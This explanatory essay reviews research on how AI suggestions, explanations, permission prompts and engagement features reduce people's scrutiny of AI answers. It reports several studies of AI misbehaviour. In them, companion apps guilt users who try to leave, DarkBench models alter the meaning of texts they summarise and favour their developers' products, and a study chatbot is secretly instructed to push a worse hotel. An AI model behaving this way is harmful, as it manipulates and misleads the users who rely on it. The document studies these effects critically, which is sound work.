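Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistants shifted the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants didn't notice the bias, and the team found a similar effect when it repeated the experiment with a different topic.

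In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They analysed 1,291 recorded writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their figures help explain the earlier result but don't independently replicate it. They also interviewed 19 new participants while replaying each person's writing session.

In the 2023 experiment, participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone (roughly 249 seconds instead of 269). Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 of the 249 seconds, and writers spent some of the effort they saved on composing to judge them.

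The interviews suggest that this swap matters more than the time. The grey text appeared after a pause of about two seconds, just when people were working out what to say next. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers began asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought, and they often settled for weak agreement. A participant who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another described the suggestions as "more like a default". A few began to press Tab before they had finished reading.

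Some people who rejected a suggestion then wrote a counterargument to it, so the suggestion still influenced what they wrote about. Participants still felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked, even though they had no control over which ideas appeared.

Writers with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the positive one wrote more about connecting with people around the world. People who wrote alone covered a wider range of topics than either group. Because the assistants were randomly assigned, the difference between the groups is good evidence that the suggestions influenced what people wrote. A match between suggestions and text would be weak evidence by itself, because the suggestions depended partly on what people had already typed.

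Adding an explanation to each completion would do little to make writers consider what the completions leave out. Even if the reason given for suggesting a sentence about cyberbullying were sound, the writer would still not be thinking about the friends they had made online.

Completions can also supply details that a writer can't check. In an experiment described in UChicago Data Science's *Who gets hired, paid and liked?*, people read two job candidates' CVs and then evaluated the candidates from memory, with the CVs no longer available. As they wrote their evaluations, an autocomplete tool offered phrases such as "analytical and logical approach", and people accepted its suggestions at high rates.

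Warnings have had mixed results with other kinds of AI advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which 616 people classified tissue samples. Most had help from a biased AI at first and then worked without it. A message stressing that the AI could be wrong reduced how much of its bias people picked up. But in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, warnings about a flattering chatbot did not reduce its influence. One possible reason for the difference is that a tissue sample has a right answer to look for, while a warned writer who reads a true but one-sided sentence has no error to find.

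### Code completions and unprompted help

Programmers can test a completion by running the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which developers rejected about 70% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The high rejection rate doesn't prove that they checked the suggestions carefully, because a programmer can reject a completion by typing something else.

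The same paper uses 66,329 logged interactions to study which suggestions developers accept, so that software could hide the ones they would probably reject and spare them some interruptions. But such a filter predicts which suggestions developers will reject, not which ones are wrong, so plausible mistakes would get through. The acceptance rate would also rise even if nobody checked more carefully.

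*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed 15 professional programmers who used an assistant that offered help unprompted. They did their usual work in a JetBrains code editor for five days. A small notice appeared when a request to the AI was ambiguous, when the programmer had declined an AI edit, or when they had committed code (saved finished work to the project's history). Clicking the notice opened a panel with a proposed improvement, a short rationale and some code. Applying the change took a separate click, so the panel showed programmers the rationale before they decided.

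Programmers opened the panel after 52% of the 155 notices that followed a commit, 46% of the 35 for ambiguous requests, and 31% of the 39 that followed a declined edit. One programmer compared the notices after declined edits to advertising. Timing seems to matter, perhaps because people who have just finished something are ready to review it.

Opening rates were stable over the five days, but the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8. The people who stopped may have been those who found the notices least helpful, so the stable rates may not mean that the notices stayed useful.

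### Suggested replies and follow-up questions

Many chatbots ask a question with a choice of replies before they answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI to make everyday decisions, such as which smart lock to buy and how to get it installed. For half of them, the AI asked two questions about their preferences, each with two possible replies, before recommending a plan. Two of each person's three plans broke a stated requirement, for example by having a lock arrive in two weeks when the user needed it installed within one.

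| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Difference (points) | 22 | 24 |

Answering the questions made people accept more plans of both kinds, but they could still tell the two kinds apart about as well as before. They felt better understood and more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

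Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the AI used people's replies to fit the plan to their preferences. The other group's plans were based on randomly chosen preferences, so that group had more good reasons to ask for changes.

A difference within the group that answered questions is harder to attribute to other causes. People in this group accepted 60% of the plans when the flaw was in a part that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They also named the flaw less often when a question had covered that part (23%, compared with 37%). Someone who has just said they want to install the lock themselves may feel that installation is settled and not notice that the lock will arrive too late.

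Follow-up buttons influence what people ask next, and chat may already encourage people to start with narrow questions. In a diary study reported in *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), ChatGPT users described starting with a narrow or specific query in 32 of 98 entries, compared with 5 of 140 for Google users. The researchers treat these counts as a rough guide, not measurements. Buttons that continue the same line of questioning could keep people on it.

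Suggested questions can also broaden a search. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025) describes interviews with 20 people who had seen prompts to reflect while using an AI search tool. Several said the prompts had led them to ask follow-up questions or look at sources. One realised they had been writing only about positive effects because those were what the AI had given them. The insurance clerk could reconsider a decision by clicking a button reading "What would make this claim suspicious?", which takes no more effort than clicking "Draft the letter" and treating the decision as made.

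### The explanation's own default

Designers also choose whether an explanation starts open or collapsed, how many clicks away it is and when it appears. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) describes how a company could provide explanations while discouraging people from using them. An investment app could preselect "hide explanations" during set-up and present this as a way to reduce clutter. Other products could bury the explanation in the profile settings or split the details across a series of links. A travel site could start a countdown on the price as soon as a customer opens the reasons for a recommendation.

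These are possible designs, and Chromik and colleagues didn't measure their effects. Designers can also create the same layouts without meaning to deceive anyone. For example, a designer might collapse a panel because users had complained about a crowded screen. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) uses its title phrase for unintended harms from explanations.

Every extra click adds to the effort of checking. If half the remaining clerks gave up at each click, half would see an explanation one click away and one in eight would see one three clicks away. The real decline may be less steep, because people who have clicked once are probably more determined than average. Franklin borrows the term "sludge" for obstacles that discourage people from acting in their own interest, and recommends that designers look for and remove such obstacles in AI explanations.

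Whether people open a source depends on more than how many clicks away it is. Chapekis and colleagues found that people hardly ever opened the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, sources were also one click away, but people opened them for 37% of plans after answering questions and 46% otherwise. Those participants were paid and told to evaluate the plans, while most people on Google just wanted an answer.

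Leaving an explanation open does not ensure that people read it, and some participants in the nurse-scheduling study never noticed the reasons on the screen. An open panel also takes up space that could show the evidence. For the clerk, a collapsed list of factors beside large photographs of the car might be better than an open list that pushes the photographs off the screen.

Order matters too. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment on four publicly debated topics, in which AI summaries moved people's attitudes towards the position presented. The shift was stronger when the summary was at the top of the results page than in the middle, although placement made no such difference to people's intended behaviour or policy support. Seeing the conclusion first may affect how a reader interprets everything below it. Putting the factors above the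 word "Pay" would at least give the clerk a chance to consider them first.

At the other extreme, Chromik and colleagues imagine a shop that explains a recommendation only after the customer has ordered. By then the explanation can help the customer return the item or complain, but not decide whether to buy it.

### When a suggestion is worth accepting

Suggestions save effort and are often right, and without them people may not know what they can ask for. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) compared ways of searching for live events. One person who had only a chat box asked for food events, although the site listed only music, sports, and arts and theatre. A drop-down list would have shown the available categories. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) studied 28 people. Those whose AI started the conversation reported much less effort than those who started it themselves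 (2.74 compared with 4.52) and felt just as much in control.

Experiments on crowd workers may also exaggerate how readily people accept bad suggestions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes three studies that gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker signs of overreliance, and four others with experts that found none. These studies are few, and the pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues were experts too, but the results are a reason not to assume that experienced clerks would behave like participants on Prolific.

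For routine work, an employer can set the saving against the harm. Let s be the value of the time a suggestion saves, L the loss from a mistake, and e and h the error rates with and without suggestions. Suggestions are worthwhile when:

s > (e − h) × L

If prefilled values reduce errors, the employer gains from both the time saved and the fewer mistakes. If they increase errors, the result depends on how much the extra mistakes cost. For a clerk paid $24 an hour, a prefilled repair cost that saves 30 seconds saves the employer 20 cents. That covers one extra mistake in every 250 claims if a mistake costs $50, or one in every 10,000 if it costs $2,000.

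The employer can only make this calculation if someone finds the mistakes. A programmer may discover a bad completion when the code fails a test, and the writer of a routine email can quickly see whether "Thanks for your message" fits. A wrong repair cost may never be noticed unless somebody checks a sample of claims without seeing the AI's figure. An opinion may have no right answer to compare it with, and people whose views have moved towards the assistant's will tend to agree more with its next suggestion.

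## How accepting answers becomes automatic

An insurance clerk who accepts AI answers on claims may see the same panel forty times in a morning. The factors explaining the answer change with each claim, but the Accept button stays in the same place, and pressing it closes the claim and opens the next one. The panel is therefore a stable cue for a repeated response with a reliable outcome. After enough repetitions, seeing the panel can be enough to make the clerk press Accept, without deciding each time whether to read the factors.

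Accepting the AI's answer also closes the claim whether the payment is right or wrong. Opening the explanation delays closing the claim and usually only confirms the answer.

### Habit, habituation and complacency

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes habit from habituation. A habit is a learned action that a cue sets off automatically because the action has served a purpose before. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something seen repeatedly. It requires no action or reward, happens without awareness, and occurs even in single-celled organisms. A clerk who has habituated to the list of factors barely notices it, even while thinking hard about the claim, whereas a clerk with a habit of accepting may look at the list and press the button anyway.

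Habit, habituation and a deliberate decision to save time can all lead to complacency. Accepting answers out of habit isn't complacent if errors are rare and have minor consequences.

Some older experiments on security warnings suggest that both processes matter. In one that Vance and colleagues review, people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons changed position at random. The experimenters attributed this to less habituation, but moving a button also interrupts a practised hand movement, so habit explains the result at least as well. In another, people remembered their answers to earlier warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the risk had changed.

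### Checking for rare errors

When an AI makes fewer mistakes, checking its answers is worth less and gives people less encouragement to keep checking. If a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, a clerk who checks 100 answers spends 100 minutes however many errors there are, but finds fewer of them when the AI makes fewer.

| | AI wrong 20% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
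| Errors among 100 answers | 20 | 2 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 1.6 |
| Checks for each error caught | 6.25 | 62.5 |
| Chance that 50 checks in a row find nothing | 0.02% | 45% |

The effort is the same in both columns, but with the more accurate AI the clerk works about an hour to find one error. Nearly half of the clerks using it would check 50 answers, find no errors, and could easily conclude that checking was a waste of time.

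Checking would still save the insurer money. At $24 an hour, 62.5 one-minute checks cost $25, and the error they catch might have cost $2,000.

Research on visual search gives reason to doubt the table's assumption that the clerk stays equally good at spotting errors as they become rarer. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too. If rarity halved the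 clerk's catch rate to 40%, the clerk would catch an average of only 0.8 errors in 100 checks of the more accurate AI.

One cause of the effect looks like a habit. People who keep answering "nothing there" can develop a bias towards that key and press it before they have finished looking. Another cause is wandering attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

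The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to slow down and having them work in pairs. The only one that improved detection was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were frequent and people were told whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), offering larger rewards for some targets than for others helped, although rarity had a stronger influence than reward.

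Adding a second reviewer may help less than an employer expects. If two clerks each miss 20% of errors, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns of this problem in labeling blood cell images, because reviewers who all see few abnormal cells can start making the same mistakes.

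A clerk judging an AI's reasons starts with an answer that is nearly always right, whereas someone looking for a knife in an X-ray starts without one. This probably makes the AI's rare errors even easier to miss than the knife.

### Warnings seen many times

The best evidence on habituation to a computer interface comes from security warnings. Like an AI's explanation, a warning appears in a familiar box, and its text may or may not matter each time. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes an earlier brain-imaging study that found a large drop in visual-processing activity after only the second exposure to a warning.

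Vance and colleagues extended this work over five days. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 40 warnings, four times each, mixed with images of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed between showings, for example by turning red or jiggling.

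Activity in visual areas of the brain fell with repetition. The average number of times people's eyes paused on an image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Attention declined more slowly for the warnings that changed appearance.

Someone who already knows a warning can recognise it at a glance, so looking at it less does not necessarily mean checking it less well. The researchers therefore ran a field experiment to measure what people did. For three working weeks, 102 students used an app store that the researchers had built but presented as an independent business. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

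Four permissions were forbidden, such as those for deleting the user's photos or charging purchases to their credit card. Every student had passed a quiz on these rules. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and about a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission.

| | Start of the three weeks | End |
|---|---|---|
| Risky apps refused, warning always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
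| Risky apps refused, warning changed its appearance | 87% | 76% |
| Risky apps refused, all students | 87% | 64% |

Each additional exposure to the unchanging warning cut the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%. The effect of a single exposure was small, but the average student saw about 71 warnings.

Fading attention seems to have caused at least part of the decline. Students who saw the changing warnings refused more risky apps, even though a change such as a red background gave them no new information about an app's danger. Learning or boredom could also have contributed. Nobody's photos disappeared, so students may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms, or they may have just wanted to finish the day's task.

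The field experiment also found some recovery after a day or more without warnings, but the evidence is weak (z = 1.90, significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test).

The permissions in these warnings differed from app to app, so students who stopped reading them missed information they hadn't seen before. Similarly, a clerk whose screen always lists three factors in the same place and typeface could miss it when the third factor is "photographs do not match the description", because the panel looks much as it did for the previous four hundred claims.

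### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a user's computer, have produced a similar problem at a much larger scale. Many ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking to approve stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its Claude Code agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work. About 62% of users have either used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

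A 97% approval rate is poor evidence of carelessness, because most commands are routine and approving them is correct. The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. Users may reject a safe plan because they wanted something different, but they have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, a research company hired 1,053 testers to use an AI agent in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

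Repetition within the session can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other software. They also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. Fatigue may not fully explain the later decline. Testers who approve everything without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so those tested late may have been hastier to begin with. It's unclear from Anthropic's account whether the timing was random.

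Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The company had an interest in making human review look bad, but the gap is very large. The automated check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the check had allowed.

### Following users for weeks or months

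Few experiments last long enough to show how people's use of AI advice changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose splitting the overall effect of an AI into two parts:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

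Suppose clerks who have never used the AI decide 80% of today's claims correctly, compared with 88% for clerks using it for the first time and 84% for clerks who have used it for months. The immediate effect is +8 points, the habituation effect is −4, and the overall effect is +4. A trial that reported only the overall effect would hide the decline. "Habituation" is broader here than in psychology, because it covers any change that comes with exposure to the AI. The habituation effect would be positive if clerks learned from experience when to doubt the AI.

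Such changes are hard to see in a common trial design, where each person gets the AI's advice on randomly chosen cases. The advice may already have changed how that person decides the cases without it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend staggering both when people gain access and when they lose it, so that researchers can compare new, experienced and former users on the same day.

Observational studies have followed people for longer, but their designs are weaker. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at one German institute three times over about six months.

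| | First survey (21 people) | Second (36) | Third (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily | 52.4% | 63.8% | 95.7% |
| Rated AI's reliability (1 to 8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Thought first, then used the internet, then ChatGPT | 14.3% | 25.7% | 39.1% |
| Thought first, then used paper, sketches and books | 38.1% | 17.1% | 21.7% |

AI became part of the daily routine for nearly everyone in the third survey, and ratings of its reliability rose a little. People felt less able to prove that an answer was right on harder problems, and their accuracy fell from 95.2% on a simple percentage problem to 47.8% on the most complex one. These results compare easy problems with hard ones, so they don't show how experience with AI affects people. The study also did not record whether anyone checked answers less.

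Some of the change over time may also reflect who answered, since people joined and left between surveys and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. All respondents were volunteers from one academic community, and the study had no comparison group or statistical test. It provides reasonable evidence that AI use became routine at this institute, but hardly any evidence about complacency.

*Tailored to you* (2026), which took daily measurements, found that people's perceptions of an AI's competence and usefulness depended more on sustained exposure to it than on whether it was personalised to them. These perceptions are also attitudes, not measures of whether people check the AI's answers.

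Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, summarises a four-week study of AI fact-checking by Rani and colleagues. People judged claims better while the AI was helping them, but their accuracy on new claims, tested without help just after each session, declined over the weeks. The study had no group without AI, so harder claims or tiredness could also explain the decline. If people's own judgement did get worse, they would also catch fewer of an AI's mistakes.

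Repetition doesn't always lead to more acceptance. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who received AI advice on every question engaged with it less and less. When the AI sometimes declined to advise, experts continued to accept its advice and gave more correct final answers. The advice in this experiment was sound, so ignoring it didn't help them. The evidence is modest (p = 0.036 for the difference between experts and non-experts in final accuracy), and non-experts showed no clear benefit. But it suggests that people can come to ignore an AI's answers as well as its reasons, which would lead to underreliance.

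### What failures teach

Experience can also make people more careful. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites an experiment by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had seen an automated aid fail checked its advice more than people who had only heard that it could. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," but another had begun to verify more after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

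Seeing an agent fail may make people more careful only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's work was correct, some failed visibly, and some contained a silent defect that passed the available checks. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Eleven cases are too few to measure the drop precisely, but one correct task seems to have undone much of the extra care. Participants did not adjust their confidence to match how often they missed defects.

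Trattner offers a simple formula for how people might update their view of an AI. Let ρ₀ (rho) be the reliability they have been told to expect, n the number of answers whose outcome they have seen, m the number that proved right, and κ (kappa) the number of observed answers that the original statement is worth to them:

perceived reliability = (κ × ρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Suppose the insurer tells a clerk that the AI is right 90% of the time, and the clerk gives this as much weight as 20 observed claims. The AI then gets 45 of the clerk's next 50 claims right. With accurate feedback, the clerk's estimate of the AI's accuracy stays at (18 + 45)/70 = 90%. But if nobody notices the five bad payments, the clerk counts all 50 claims as successes, and the estimate rises to (18 + 50)/70 = 97%. The clerk now sees less reason to check the AI, even though it has not improved. Trattner supports the model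 with simulations rather than data, so it shows how such an illusion could arise but doesn't measure how often it does.

Experience can correct this habit only if people find out what happened after they accepted an answer, and at work they often learn only about the answers they rejected. If a clerk rejects an AI's recommendation to pay a valid claim, the customer will complain, but a customer who is overpaid because the clerk accepted the AI's recommendation probably won't. A clerk who learned only from complaints like these would come to see rejecting the AI's answer as the main way to make a mistake.

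The feedback also has to come from somewhere other than the AI and identify the case. A clerk told only "You approved three bad claims last quarter" has a reason to worry but doesn't know what to look for. With feedback such as "The AI missed water damage below the door line in these three photographs", the clerk knows which claims to examine. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) discusses a diagnostic-learning study in which people's later accuracy without AI depended on how the earlier support was arranged, particularly on whether they had received feedback on each case. The paper cautions that people may have become readier to give a particular diagnosis without getting better at telling cases apart.

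Collecting this feedback takes more audits when the AI is more accurate. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, an insurer must audit 14 randomly chosen claims if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and 149 if it is wrong 2% of the time. Auditing the kinds of claim most likely to go wrong would find mistakes faster, though clerks who saw only those examples might distrust the AI too much.

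### Training people or rearranging the screen

Researchers who watched medical practitioners skip explanations in a mock-up prescription tool proposed two ways to break such habits but tested neither. One is to train users, for example with material on how explanations help people judge the AI and what can go wrong when they ignore them. The other is to restructure the screen so that the habitual response no longer fits, for example by showing the explanation before the recommendation.

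The app-store experiment gives some reason to doubt that training is enough. The students had passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions and still rated them as very worrying after three weeks (6.03 out of 7 on average), yet they had become increasingly likely to install apps that requested them. Training may help people who don't understand an explanation more than those who have stopped noticing it.

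Rearranging the screen changes the cue. A clerk who sees the factors first, before there is an answer to accept, can't respond to the panel in the usual way. But the new layout becomes familiar too, and clerks may learn to scroll past the factors to reach the word "Pay". The warnings that kept changing only slowed the decline, and an interface that changed every day would irritate people with forty claims to finish. Features that bring people back to a product more often would also give them more practice at whatever response the new layout allows.

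The practitioners wanted more control over the explanations, such as choosing which factors to see and in what order. This might make the explanations more useful, but the researchers worried that it could also encourage new habits. For example, a clerk who hides the photograph check because it has never mattered will not see it in a case where it does.

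## Features built to bring users back

Companies send notifications to increase use of their tools, but these messages could also lead people to examine AI answers less closely. For example, an insurance clerk might see "Three new claims are ready to review" at seven in the evening and decide the claims on a small phone screen while making dinner. Hurried visits like this leave less time for each answer, and extra visits give people more practice at accepting answers. People may also be reluctant to doubt a chatbot that feels like a friend.

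### How each feature could affect scrutiny

Notifications increase use by reminding people of the product when they aren't thinking about it, and streaks give people something to lose if they miss a day. Both give people more practice using the product. In the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, each extra exposure to an unchanging warning cut the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%. If AI answers had the same effect, 30 extra answers would cut the odds of rejecting a bad one by more than half (0.973³⁰ ≈ 0.44). The effect may well be smaller for AI answers, which vary more than warnings do.

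Users can spend more time in a product while spending less time on each answer. Suppose a clerk normally spends 20 minutes on ten claims, and reminders increase this to 30 minutes on 20 claims. Total time has risen by half, but the average time per claim has dropped from two minutes to 90 seconds.

A variable reward is one that people can't predict, such as a slot machine's payout. A chatbot's "try again" button can work this way even if nobody designed it to, because the next answer may be better. Someone who dislikes an answer can press the button until they get one they like, instead of working out what was wrong with the first. The button can also help people notice errors, because if two versions contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

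A product that remembers a user's job and past conversations saves them from explaining everything again, which gives them a reason to return and not switch to a competitor. Memory also lets the AI tailor the reasons it gives to the person. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI dialogue became more persuasive when the system had information about the person. Memory could also help with checking, for example by reminding a clerk that they missed water damage in a similar claim last month.

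A chatbot's warmth can bring users back by making them attached to it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop in which time with a chatbot increases emotional reliance, which leads to more time with the chatbot. A tenant who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year may feel rude asking it to prove what it said about their deposit. But attachment may not extend to every kind of advice. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred to ask chatbots direct, factual questions and took complex or subjective ones to human experts.

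An appeal to stay, such as "You're leaving already?", increases use by making people uncomfortable about leaving. It may also delay checking, because people often have to leave a chat to verify its answers. A tenant checking a chatbot's advice, for example, would need to open the tenancy agreement or ring a housing adviser.

### Farewell messages and DarkBench

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an audit of six AI companion apps. A language model played the user. After the app had replied four times, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the response. They did this 200 times for each app and sorted the manipulative responses into six tactics. These tactics included implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye.

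The audit used a simulated user, so it could measure only the messages the apps send. The paper's later experiments found that such messages kept people chatting after they had said goodbye. This finding doesn't show whether people examine what a chatbot tells them, because someone who stays to reassure it may not be judging any factual claim.

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour in language models, used AI to generate more, and sent all 660 to 14 models. Three of the 14 then judged whether the responses, including their own, showed the targeted behaviour.

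| Category | What counted | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% | 52–94% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is | 77% | 41–97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful material, such as misinformation | 55% | 15–86% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting itself as a person or as having feelings | 35% | 1–76% |
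| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 1–64% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views, even slightly dishonestly | 13% | 1–32% |

The average across the six categories was 48%. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe this as dark patterns in roughly half of conversations, but they don't mention that the prompts were written to provoke them. Ordinary conversations would probably produce much lower rates. The models are also old, with the newest from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Kran and colleagues could not test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots.

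The wide ranges suggest that developers have some control over these behaviours. The abstract goes further, saying some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but a model's responses can't show what its designers intended.

Of the benchmark's categories, user retention is closest to the features in this section, but sneaking, in which an AI changes the meaning of a text it summarizes, may matter more for whether people examine what an AI tells them. A clerk who reads an AI's summary of a policy would have to open the policy to discover such a change. The benchmark had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often people would check.

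### Warnings inside a conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether people resist manipulation better when warned. They recruited 150 people through Prolific to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten of the 28 turns, hidden instructions made the chatbot use a DarkBench pattern, and the study covered every pattern except user retention. Participants then accepted or declined the chatbot's suggestion, or chose between two named options. In one case the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than the alternative.

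For some participants, a separate AI model monitored the conversation for manipulative patterns. When it detected one, an animated dog barked and a message named the pattern and invited the participant to reconsider. One group could dismiss the message, while another had to type a reply before continuing. Two other groups had no warnings but read a briefing on the five patterns beforehand. One of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Everyone could flag any message they found manipulative.

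| Help given (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's steer | Flagged manipulative turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically reliable difference to how often they followed the chatbot. The difference was clearest in the hotel choice, where half of the people with no help (15 people) chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those with the dismissible warning (four people). Requiring a reply to the warning had no clear benefit, but the two warning groups did not differ reliably from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra step did harm.

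Following the chatbot's steer is also different from overreliance. Apart from the hotel, many of the decisions had no wrong answer, and a good suggestion might follow an insincere compliment. Testing whether the warnings improved judgement would also require data on how often people accepted suggestions at ordinary turns. Participants made choices at some of those turns, but the reported results cover only the manipulative ones. The results therefore can't distinguish people who judged suggestions better from people whom the dog's warnings had made suspicious of everything.

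The monitor also raised many false alarms. In the group with dismissible warnings, it caught an average of 8.7 of the ten planned manipulations and raised 4.1 alarms at turns where the script called for no manipulation, so about a third of its alarms were false. People tolerated this for a session of 30 to 40 minutes. After several weeks, they might get used to the dog's barking and stop looking up.

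### Recognising manipulation and being influenced by it

Four in five participants flagged nothing, but flagging is a weak measure of what people noticed. Only the briefed groups had learned beforehand what to look for, and people who had just seen a warning had little reason to flag the same message. Participants' later ratings of how much manipulation had occurred didn't differ reliably between groups. The dismissible warning therefore changed decisions without measurably increasing awareness.

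Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues in which people who recognised manipulative designs still reported being influenced by them. The study takes its title from a participant who said, "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it." People can be wrong about what influenced them, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment that recorded choices. Participants who correctly identified that an assistant was steering them still often picked the product it promoted.

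Some of those people may simply have liked the product. Recognising a sales pitch doesn't reveal whether the product is good. A traveller who notices that the chatbot is pushing one hotel still has to open both listings to compare the prices and ratings. Teaching people to spot manipulation can help them recognise when to examine an answer, but they must then examine it themselves.

### The dispute over addiction

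*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* treats the heaviest chatbot use as addiction and divides it into three types: escapist role play, attachment to companions, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people keep pursuing questions. In CNA's *If AI is addictive, who is responsible* (2026), an academic argues that a significant amount of data shows that heavy chatbot use leads to behaviour associated with addiction.

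The think tank ITIF (2026) objects to European plans to regulate "addictive design". Its head of European tech, Patrick Grady, says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the European Commission confuses addiction with attention and engagement. He argues that a definition based on "excessive" use could also cover books and television.

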